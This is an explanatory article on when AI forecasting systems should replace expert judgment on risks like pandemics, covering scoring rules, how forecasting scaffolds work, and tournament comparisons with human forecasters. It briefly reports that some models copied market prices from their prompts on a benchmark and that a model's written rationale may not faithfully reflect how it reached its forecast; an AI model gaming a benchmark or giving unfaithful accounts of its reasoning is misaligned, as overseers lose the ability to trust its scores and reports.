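# When AI forecasts should replace expert judgment about high-stakes risks

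## The forecasters, the scores and the meaning of replacement

An AI forecaster is a system built on one or more large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answers a question about the future with a probability. These systems have improved fast. In a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of the ten best trailed ten professional human forecasters by a margin that was not statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). Governments have so far relied mostly on people with professional knowledge for judgments about pandemics, wars, financial crises and, lately, accidents with AI itself. It is still unclear when an AI forecaster's probability should replace theirs.

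Suppose a health agency must decide whether to order bird flu vaccine for forty million people before the virus has begun to spread between humans. The order costs several hundred million dollars, and the doses expire. The agency's epidemiologists put the chance of sustained human spread within a year at 15%, a crowd of volunteer forecasters puts it at 5%, and an AI forecaster puts it at 2%. These figures are invented, but the 177 people who forecast on Metaculus' *Human transmission of H5N1 before 2026* (2024) also had a combined estimate of 5%. The vaccine looks like cheap insurance at 15% but may look like waste at 2%, and buying becomes worthwhile at some probability in between. To settle on a probability, the agency has to decide whose forecast to rely on.

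### What each forecaster draws on

Domain experts work on the risk professionally, and much of what they know is never recorded in a database. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Ebola specialists during the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, most of them from the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Such experts can consider which areas become hard to reach in which season, or reports that fighting is about to close a district to response teams. In about half of the 40 interviews, the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there within the past two weeks. This knowledge does not guarantee that an expert can estimate probabilities well, and many domain experts have no forecasting record.

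Superforecasters have the record and usually lack the specialism. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, and it denotes people selected for a long run of accurate probability forecasts, most of them generalists. Metaculus chooses its professional forecasters on similar grounds, looking at their track record and at how clearly they have explained their reasoning. They bring method, plus a feel for how things tend to go. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, suspects that this feel is partly a stopgap, because people fall back on judgment where a full analysis would take them too long. (He has worked with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

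A crowd forecast combines many people's probabilities into one, by a median, an average or a market price. It works when people err in different directions, because their errors then cancel. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases over 15 months, and the combined forecast was more accurate than any individual's. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Traders have a financial incentive to research the event, but also to look for loopholes in the contract's wording.

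AI forecasters can read more than any of these people, and faster. According to de Neufville, Preseen's system worked through Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's files to answer one tournament question. AI forecasts are also cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These systems lack the Ebola specialists' kind of access, so they can account for a closed road only after somebody has written about it.

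### What makes a question scorable

The three answers about colds agree well, but nobody can check their accuracy before 2040, and it may be impossible even then. The FutureSearch answer included a warning that the United States has no routine nationwide count of colds, and the human forecaster's range depended on an ambiguity in the wording.

A scorable question needs wording that two strangers would read the same way, a deadline, and a named source that settles the answer. Writing one takes fussy attention to detail. For example, a question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, depended on the phrase "sustained human-to-human transmission", so it included the World Health Organization's definition. It also specified which side of the Bosphorus counts as Europe.

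Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, pose a different problem because they can't be scored if the condition isn't met. On Metaculus, 25 people forecast a 5% chance that the United States would see 10,000 or more human cases of H5 bird flu by the end of 2025 if the virus began to pass between people. It did not, so the platform annulled the question and the forecast will never be scored.

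Many of the questions officials ask about catastrophes are conditional, such as how many people would die if the virus adapted, or how far markets would fall if the blockade began. Forecasts on these questions can't be scored unless the condition is met. Other questions have deadlines decades away, or use phrases like "a serious AI accident" that no agency tracks. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The track records of both human and AI forecasters therefore come from questions that could be scored, and they are only indirect evidence of how well either can forecast catastrophes.

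### Scoring a probability

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that most forecasting research still uses. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between that and the forecast probability, square it, and average over all questions. Lower is better. Perfect foresight earns 0, total error earns 1, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the figures in that paper run from 0 to 2.)

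The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and takes its logarithm. Written as a penalty it is −ln(p), so lower is again better. Here are both scores for three forecasts that the Ebola experts made, averaged across the panel, about health zones in the Congo:

| Forecast | What happened | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
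| 82% that Mabalako would reach the two-case threshold in December | 38 cases | (0.82 − 1)² = 0.03 | −ln(0.82) = 0.20 |
| 72% that Mandima would reach it in December | no cases | (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52 | −ln(0.28) = 1.27 |
| 0% that Beni would reach 20 cases in January | 22 cases | (0 − 1)² = 1.00 | −ln(0) = infinite |

The average Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as forecasting 50% each time. But these three cases were hand-picked and misrepresent the panel's performance. Over the whole study, Munday and colleagues found that the experts' combined forecasts did about as well as two mathematical models of the epidemic.

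The last row shows how the two scores differ, which matters for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. The Brier score therefore barely reflects a tenfold disagreement, which in the case of a pandemic could decide whether a stockpile exists. The logarithmic score has the opposite weakness, because a single forecast of 0% for an event that then happens can ruin an otherwise excellent record. Platforms that use it therefore tend to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

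Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score a line of algebra proves it. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects a score of

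p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the reported probability, and it is zero when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10% expects a score of 0.09 for reporting 10%, 0.10 for reporting zero and 0.13 for reporting 30%. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, reporting 10% would have an expected score of 0.18 and reporting zero would have a better one of 0.10. That rule rewards forecasters for denying every risk they consider unlikely, and an agency that graded its advisers by it would discourage them from warning it about those risks. The guarantee that honest forecasts score best under the squared rule assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, which is doubtful when a health ministry reads a forecast about a pandemic.

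A score means little without a comparison, because it depends on how hard the questions were. Anyone can score well on questions with obvious answers. Fair comparisons therefore give every forecaster the same questions.

Calibration, a separate property, is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Forecasters can correct such poor calibration by adjusting the probabilities they state. But a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. In a set of ten forecasts that Brier worked through, it rained three times. Someone who had said 30% on all ten occasions would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The real forecasts, which distinguished wet periods from dry ones, scored a better 0.19.

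If three pandemics occur in a century, a forecaster who says 3% every January is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for deciding when to buy vaccine. A second forecaster says 30% in ten of the years, including all three pandemic years, and 0% in the other ninety. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful to the agency buying the vaccine. Yet the two forecasters' Brier scores are 0.029 and 0.021, a gap that someone reading a leaderboard might take for noise. When events are rare, the average score is a poor way to identify the more useful forecaster.

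How the test was run matters as much as the score. In a live test, forecasters commit to their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes, so the research group Epoch AI sees no risk that the answers were in a model's training data. In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. The answers can leak in, so *AI forecasting in 2026* distrusts claims of superhuman accuracy from such tests.

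### What "replacing" an expert could mean

Suppose the AI forecaster has the best record of the three the health agency consulted. The agency could still use the AI's 2% forecast in quite different ways.

The agency could treat the number as advice. Its epidemiologists would weigh the 2% against everything else they know, and the agency would act on their conclusion. Public health bodies mostly work like this now. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly flu forecasts from academic, industry and government teams, as CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) describes. An AI model from Google was the best of them at forecasting hospital admissions, according to Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, but ranking first gives the model only influence, not the authority to make decisions. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre's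 *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) takes the same position on tools that gather scattered outbreak reports.

The agency could instead make the AI's forecast its default, planning on 2% unless an official overrides the figure and writes down why. The epidemiologists keep a veto, but if nobody acts, the agency follows the AI, and an expert with a strong hunch but no documents to support it will probably fail to change the figure. Recording the overrides also lets the agency score them, once there are enough, and learn whether they are more or less accurate than the default.

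Finally, a forecast could trigger action without human review, which would save time. An order would go out whenever the probability crossed a preset threshold. *EpiGuard* (2026) presents an autonomous platform that assesses evidence with language models, draws on a pool of forecasting models and writes its own outbreak reports. Its developers tested whether it could anticipate outbreaks, including one of the intestinal infection cyclosporiasis, before the official alert. The platform produces warnings, but a health department that automatically released vaccine in response to one would be delegating the decision as well as the forecast.

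A track record that is ample for using AI forecasts as advice may be far too thin for letting them trigger action automatically, because a person can still reject bad advice. In all of these arrangements, the AI supplies a probability, which is only part of what experts provide. The Ebola specialists, for example, also identified the health zones worth asking about. de Neufville adds that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so, which they can't learn from a figure of 2% alone.

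A high-stakes risk is one where the loss would be very large or irreversible, history offers few comparable cases, and feedback on forecasts comes slowly. Seasonal flu kills many people but falls outside this definition because it returns every winter and forecasts can be scored within months. In August 2025, CDC experts published an outlook for the 2025–26 respiratory season. The following year, the CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reported that the overall peak had fallen within the expected range but the individual diseases had not behaved as the experts expected. An agency that gets such a report every year can adjust which forecasters it trusts.

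Flu pandemics follow no such schedule. They came in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The benchmarks that rank AI forecasters can't quickly make up for the shortage of outcomes either. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that on ForecastBench, one of the best-known benchmarks, the questions resolved so far skew toward the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has an interest in the point, but the point is correct. If the agency's epidemiologists repeat their 15% forecast every year and the AI forecaster repeats its 2%, a decade without a pandemic has a probability of about 20% if the epidemiologists are right and about 82% if the AI is. Ten years without a pandemic would therefore favour the AI by roughly four to one. That would be suggestive but well short of proof, and the agency's vaccine order is due this year.

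## How an AI forecaster arrives at a probability

The health agency asked its AI forecaster whether bird flu would spread in a sustained way between humans within a year. The forecaster gave a probability of 2% after several steps, any of which could have changed the figure. Such a system is built around a base model, which is a general-purpose language model such as GPT-5 or Claude. Developers add a program, called a scaffold, that fetches news, runs the model several times and turns the answers into one number. They have described enough of these systems to show how one would handle the agency's question.

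### Reading the question and finding evidence

The system first has to read the question's wording correctly. If "sustained" excludes small family clusters, a farm worker who infects two relatives doesn't count. A model that misses this will forecast a more likely event than the one the agency asked about, and later steps probably won't correct the mistake. Some developers in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, or "bots", reported that misread criteria and edge cases cause catastrophic misses. GreeneiBot2, the winner, takes screenshots of the web pages linked in a question's criteria and has a model read them. Bots have also mistaken open questions for settled ones and submitted near-certain forecasts, so Metaculus's own prompt includes a statement that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied".

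Some systems then split the question into smaller ones. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes one of the strongest, from the company Cassi. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves documents, and filters them for relevance and recency. For bird flu, the sub-questions might be how many people have caught the virus this year and whether any of them had no contact with animals.

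In the simplest systems, the program runs one round of searches and pastes the results into the prompt. In an agentic search, the model chooses each query after reading the previous results, so a news item about a cluster of cases can lead it to look for the laboratory findings. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an agentic system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On past questions, with the same search provider, agentic search had a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.117 for a single round of searches.

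Search matters most when events are changing quickly. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Without search, the base model evidently made confident forecasts from knowledge that was more than a year out of date. An old article that gets past the date filter can cause similar errors on a smaller scale.

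Search can't find unpublished reports, such as one the agency's epidemiologists received this morning about a suspicious cluster. The agency could paste them into the prompt if it is willing to send them to the company that runs the model.

### From evidence to a number

Metaculus has published the prompt for its template bots, a set of simple forecasters that it enters in its own tournaments. The prompt has the model play a professional forecaster in a job interview and gives it the question, the criteria for resolving it, a news summary and today's date. The model first writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes, and then gives a probability.

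For bird flu, the virus in the No scenario might keep killing poultry and occasionally infect a farm worker. The Yes scenario might involve a mutation, followed by a cluster of human cases that spreads faster than contact tracers can follow. The prompt contains no formula for turning the two scenarios into a percentage, and the model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of its text.

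Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. It could push a bird flu forecast too low, though, and the agency would be slow to discover the error.

Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged toward 50%, answering perhaps 60% where 85% was warranted, or 95% when the outcome was already certain. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on people's ratings of chatbot answers. Hedging would raise the forecast for an unlikely event such as a pandemic, while the status-quo advice would lower it. Nobody can tell from a 2% forecast alone which effect was larger.

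### Repeating the forecast and combining the answers

If the agency asked the same system again, it might get 4%. Language models generate text partly at random, so one run may miss an important article and another may use the wrong base rate (how often such events have happened before). Developers therefore repeat the forecast. Metaculus's template bots run the prompt five times, and the AIA Forecaster makes ten independent runs, each with its own searches. Cassi uses several models, then has another model read their reasoning and produce the final forecast.

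Alur and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first five runs. Having a model read all ten answers and settle on a single forecast did worse than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model did better when it identified the disagreements and ran new searches to resolve them. If two runs cite different counts of human cases, for instance, the supervisor can look up the count. Its forecast replaces the average only when it reports high confidence.

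Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but if all ten runs rely on the same mistaken article, the average will be wrong too. Adding more systems doesn't always help either. In the summer 2026 tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did far worse against the professionals than a team of the best ten.

### Correcting the calibration

Developers who find that a model hedges can push its forecasts outward with a formula. The usual method, Platt scaling, converts the probability p into log odds, multiplies by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back into a corrected probability p′:

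ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Developers normally fit a and b to past forecasts whose outcomes they know. Alur and colleagues instead fixed a at √3, or about 1.73, with no added constant. They took the value from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to their test questions. A forecast of 60% has log odds of 0.405. Multiplying by √3 gives 0.702, which converts back to 67%. A forecast of 50% does not change, and one on the wrong side of 50% gets worse.

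The same formula turns 9.6% into 2%. If the agency's AI forecaster uses this correction, its runs gave nearly 10% before the correction, about midway between the crowd's 5% and the epidemiologists' 15%. The formula's constant would then account for most of the apparent disagreement with the epidemiologists. There is little evidence for that constant at such low probabilities, because the largest measured gains were for forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

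On average the correction helped a good deal. Alur and colleagues tested versions of their system on past questions from ForecastBench, with OpenAI's o3 as the base model:

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| One run, with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs, with search | 0.1140 |
| Ten runs plus the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

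The supervisor may not have helped. The score was 0.0015 better with it, which is less than the 0.0017 difference between two measurements of a single run that should have agreed.

Newer systems may not need the correction. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025. But Cassi leaves it out, having found that current models are already broadly well calibrated. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that pushed their forecasts toward 0% or 100% tended to score slightly lower, though this could be due to chance. If newer models hedge less, a correction designed for older ones will make their forecasts too extreme. An agency should ask for the probability before and after correction, especially when it is small.

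### Training on resolved questions

These steps don't change the base model, but developers can also train it to forecast, using questions whose outcomes are known. They give it only information from before the outcome and have it produce several forecasts with reasoning for each. They score each forecast against what happened, and can use a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, so nobody has to judge the reasoning. They then adjust the model to make the kind of reasoning behind the better scores more likely. In a variant called direct preference optimization, they compare two attempts and train the model toward the one closer to the actual outcome.

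This training can make a small model competitive with much larger ones. Metaculus reports in its review of the field that Foresight-32B, a trained model from the company Lightning Rod, scored 0.179 on questions held back from training, while an untrained model about seven times its size scored 0.211. The company Mantic trained an open model from OpenAI to the level of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these results come from developers' private backtests, and it is often unknown how well such models do on live questions. But three entries from Torchcast, which mixes its own trained models with commercial ones, led the preliminary rankings of the live benchmark ForecastBench in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

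The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities that differ tenfold, which is a weakness when it is used for training. If the true probability is 2% and the model predicts 0.2%, the error adds only 0.0003 to its average penalty. Predicting 30% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.04, over a hundred times as much, so training corrects errors in the middle of the range but does little to correct those near zero. With the logarithmic score, the two penalties are 0.028 and 0.087, which are much closer. A buyer worried about catastrophes should therefore ask which score the developer trained on, as well as how many disasters were among the questions.

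### The base model and the program around it

Metaculus's template bots consist of little more than a model, a search and the prompt, so comparing other bots with them helps show what the surrounding program adds. In early 2025 a template bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament. Wilson and Bash, of Metaculus, concluded that the base model mattered most and that everything built around it brought marginal gains. The best standard template bot came 2nd of 96 in the next tournament, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The spring 2026 tournament was the first in which no template bot of any kind reached the top ten.

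By then most serious entrants had access to similar models, so Metaculus concluded from its fall survey of 39 developers that differences between programs now mattered much more. That fall, the top five bots beat a plain bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale of relative accuracy. Base models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good program adds as much accuracy as roughly nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because luck partly determined which five of more than a hundred bots scored best.

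The model still makes a large difference. In the spring tournament, the template bot running GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 when set to reason at length and 4.6 on the standard setting. Metaculus ran eight such pairs, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight. On ForecastBench, xAI simply gave its model standard search tools and averaged eight forecasts, yet in January 2026 it was tied with Cassi's elaborate pipeline. xAI was using an early version of Grok 4.20, while Cassi's entry ran on the older o3 and GPT-5, so the newer model had apparently made up for the simpler program.

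It is much less clear which parts of the program matter. Metaculus compared 33 features of the spring bots with their scores, and none was significantly correlated with score after correcting for the number of comparisons. Using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, and web scraping had a correlation of 0.33. Some of the fall survey's best advice also failed to hold up in the spring. Among the fall winners, the correlation with score was 0.48 for capping extreme forecasts and 0.38 for calculating base rates, but both correlations were close to zero across the spring bots.

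An agency therefore can't judge an AI forecaster from a list of its components. It needs that system's forecasting record, and even that may combine results from different versions, because Metaculus allows developers to change their bots during a season. When a vendor changes the base model, the forecaster's accuracy also changes, and the new accuracy may be untested.

### Whether the written rationale explains the number

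Most AI forecasters can supply a written rationale with the probability. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lets readers search the reasoning that Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch gave for their forecasts. An official who has to defend a vaccine decision will want a rationale, but it may not describe how the system reached its figure. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a coherent chain of reasoning may not be faithful, because a model can reach a conclusion that its own steps don't support. This is hard to catch in forecasting because readers don't yet know the outcome.

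Combining forecasts adds another gap between the rationales and the final probability. Ten runs produce ten rationales, each with its own probability, and the program then averages the probabilities and may correct the result. In the bird flu example, the ten probabilities would average nearly 10%, but the agency receives 2%, which perhaps none of the rationales supports.

Rationales are still useful for finding mistakes. A reader can spot a misdated article or a wrong definition of "sustained" without knowing how much the error affected the result. Two-thirds of the prize winners in fall 2025 manually reviewed their bots' output, and several developers caught confused dates and wrong units this way. One units error had lowered a bot's score by 80 points on a single question, while the spring winner averaged 19.

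The agency can test what influenced the forecast by removing evidence. If the rationale emphasizes a cluster of cases in one province, the agency can remove every report of that cluster, block the search from finding it again, and repeat the ten runs. If the average barely changes, the cluster had little effect on the forecast, even though the rationale emphasized it. The agency can't run the same test on its epidemiologists, because they have already read the reports.

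## Live tournaments between AI systems and people

The health agency can learn more from an AI forecaster's record on questions that nobody could yet answer than from its design. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute run the two main series that compare AI systems with skilled human forecasters on such questions. In both, the gap in accuracy is now too small to distinguish from chance. The human forecasters are generalists, however, so neither series directly tests whether an AI forecaster is more accurate than the agency's epidemiologists.

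### Ten professionals against ten bots

*FutureEval Spring Results* covers the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, Metaculus' tournament series. That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Each week Metaculus randomly picked some of the bots' upcoming questions and also gave them to ten professional forecasters, or Pros. By the end of the season, the bots and the Pros had 99 scorable questions in common.

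The Pros worked in a private tournament so the bots couldn't copy them. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period, so they may have had slightly more recent news.

Metaculus then compared a team of all ten Pros with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots that ranked highest on the questions that the Pros never saw. Ranking them on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were merely lucky there. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

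The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

When the bots forecast a 60% chance of an event and the Pros forecast 50%, the bots gain 18 points if it happens and lose 22 if it doesn't. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. An average of −1.25 means it was about 1% lower.

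| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate based on Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. That p-value means two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart about 94% of the time.

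The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons, then made up almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026. That gain is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The confidence interval also narrowed, from about 8.6 points either side to 3.6, with nearly the same number of questions. Either the two teams had come to disagree much less, or the spring questions gave them less room to disagree. The bots gained another point in summer, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

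The Pros look stronger when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In spring they took nine of the top ten places, and the best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten. This ranking somewhat overstates the Pros' advantage, because each of them could see nine colleagues' forecasts while each bot worked alone. It also uses total points, so it penalizes unanswered questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average in spring but placed 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The penalty is partly fair, since an agency needs a forecaster that reliably answers.

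The bot team that nearly matched the Pro team combined ten bots from several developers, and no agency can buy that combination as a single product. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Those differences could be due to chance, but an agency choosing one system should expect a result nearer −4.51. The human forecasters had help from AI too, since de Neufville notes that top forecasters now use it for research.

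In the spring tournament, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, which would happen only about one time in a hundred if each question were a coin toss. The bots still nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were larger. Overconfidence on the Pros' part could produce this pattern. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, the bots say 80% and the Pros say 90%. The Pros win four times out of five, by 12 points, and lose the fifth time by 69, so they score worse on average. If the bots' large wins came from giving unlikely outcomes a higher probability, that would be a good sign for an agency worried about disasters, but it would be a much weaker sign if they came from reading a news item published in the last hour.

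### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

The confidence interval for spring 2026, which is the range of gaps that the data can't rule out, runs from −4.87 to 2.37. That range includes zero, but it also includes −4, which would be a real if modest lead for the Pros. Metaculus warns against calling the result a tie because 99 questions are too few to establish that the true gap is zero.

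A small enough test will show no significant difference between almost any two forecasters, so it is a mistake to read "not significant" as "equal". *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots lost by 8.9 points in the fourth quarter of 2024, with a p-value of 0.079. That gap was not significant at the usual 5% threshold, and anyone making this mistake would have declared parity. The bots then lost the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20.03 points, both significant differences.

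To argue that the teams are equal, one has to choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then check that the whole interval fits within that gap in either direction. The spring result just passes with a tolerance of five points either way but fails with three. The summer result fails at both tolerances because its interval is wider, even though its average is closer to zero. On this test, spring is the better evidence that the teams are close. Pooling the two seasons gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1.

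More tournaments will reduce this uncertainty only slowly. If the Pros' true lead is 1.25 points and results vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions answered by both the Pros and the AI systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead. At three seasons a year, that would take more than five years.

For most purposes the agency needn't wait. A five-point gap is the difference between forecasting 60% and 57% for something that then happens, and few decisions depend on that. On questions like those in the tournament, the agency could treat the bot team and the Pros as roughly interchangeable. But the bots can make a serious error on a single question without lowering their average. Suppose the Pros correctly put the chance of a pandemic at 15% and the bots put it at 2%. Most likely no pandemic follows, and the error raises the bots' average for the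 season by 0.14 points.

### ForecastBench and its adjusted scores

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, contains only yes-or-no questions, with deadlines from a week to ten years away. A program generates the "dataset questions" from templates and public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market questions" come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The two kinds count equally toward the overall score.

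On ForecastBench, superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and AI systems have been answering new ones since. ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each set was and adjusts Brier scores for the difference. If it underestimates how hard the 2024 questions were, the superforecasters look worse than they are.

The benchmark now reports an index, equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% every time earns 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives these figures for around September 2026:

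| Forecaster | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

All of them are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight, as Harford points out. The last row is relevant to officials who might ask an ordinary chatbot for a forecast. ForecastBench runs its baseline models without access to news, and in that condition they do slightly worse than ordinary people.

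The specialized systems caught up quickly. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) still had superforecasters ahead, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. A linear extrapolation of the trend put parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' score has since worsened to about 0.097 although they made no new forecasts, presumably because more of their questions have resolved, so scores published at different dates are not comparable.

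In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.14 means that a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind them about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that the DeepMind system is still slightly worse, and does not prove that it is equally accurate. The case for equal accuracy is stronger for Cassi's system because its measured gap was so small.

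Cassi's system also scored above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no identified system had done before. The Institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The Institute's analysis suggests that these early rankings are fairly stable, but Good Judgment observed that the number of DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there fell from four in March 2026 to one in mid-April.

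### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, raised several objections to the July announcement in *Not So Fast*. The main one is that the AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, the superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure, mostly alone, and seldom updated their forecasts. An average of about eight answered each question, whereas Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16, who work as a team and revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

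These are real weaknesses in ForecastBench. The Institute acknowledges the most important one, saying in its announcement that the comparison with 2024 "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time." FutureEval does not have these weaknesses. The Metaculus Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same week and could confer and revise their forecasts for three days, yet they finished only 1.25 points ahead in spring. When Good Judgment made its case in July, it could cite Metaculus as finding the Pros ahead "by a large margin", but the spring report, published in September, superseded that finding.

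One reader made the opposite complaint to the Forecasting Research Institute. The benchmark compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The complaint is fair if the question is whether a machine is as good as a person. But an agency can hire a panel as easily as one forecaster, so the panel is the right comparison for its purposes.

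Good Judgment's second objection is that dataset questions suit machines, which can look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened before. The Institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions. Good Judgment adds that some market questions are much the same, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In April, Good Judgment could also cite superforecasters' wide lead on market questions, where their Brier score was 0.039 and the best AI system's was 0.059. That lead was gone by July. The objection still matters for the agency because neither kind of question looks much like a novel threat with little data behind it.

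The question templates have also been public since 2024, so developers can tune their systems to them, an advantage the superforecasters did not have. Some models have copied the market prices in their prompts, which makes their scores on market questions hard to interpret.

If many systems enter and all are slightly worse than the superforecasters, a few will still match them by luck, and those few will get the news coverage. FutureEval reduces this effect by using separate questions to choose its bot team. ForecastBench has no such qualifying round, but Cassi and xAI were already near the top in January, so luck is a less likely explanation for their rank in July.

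Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions as evidence that its forecasters still have an edge. In the test, an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, so the superforecasters were the most accurate, but their greater confidence would have improved a Brier score by only about 0.01 on one question, and the Fed holds just eight scheduled meetings a year. The AI part of the test was also a backtest, although the newspaper took steps to keep later information out.

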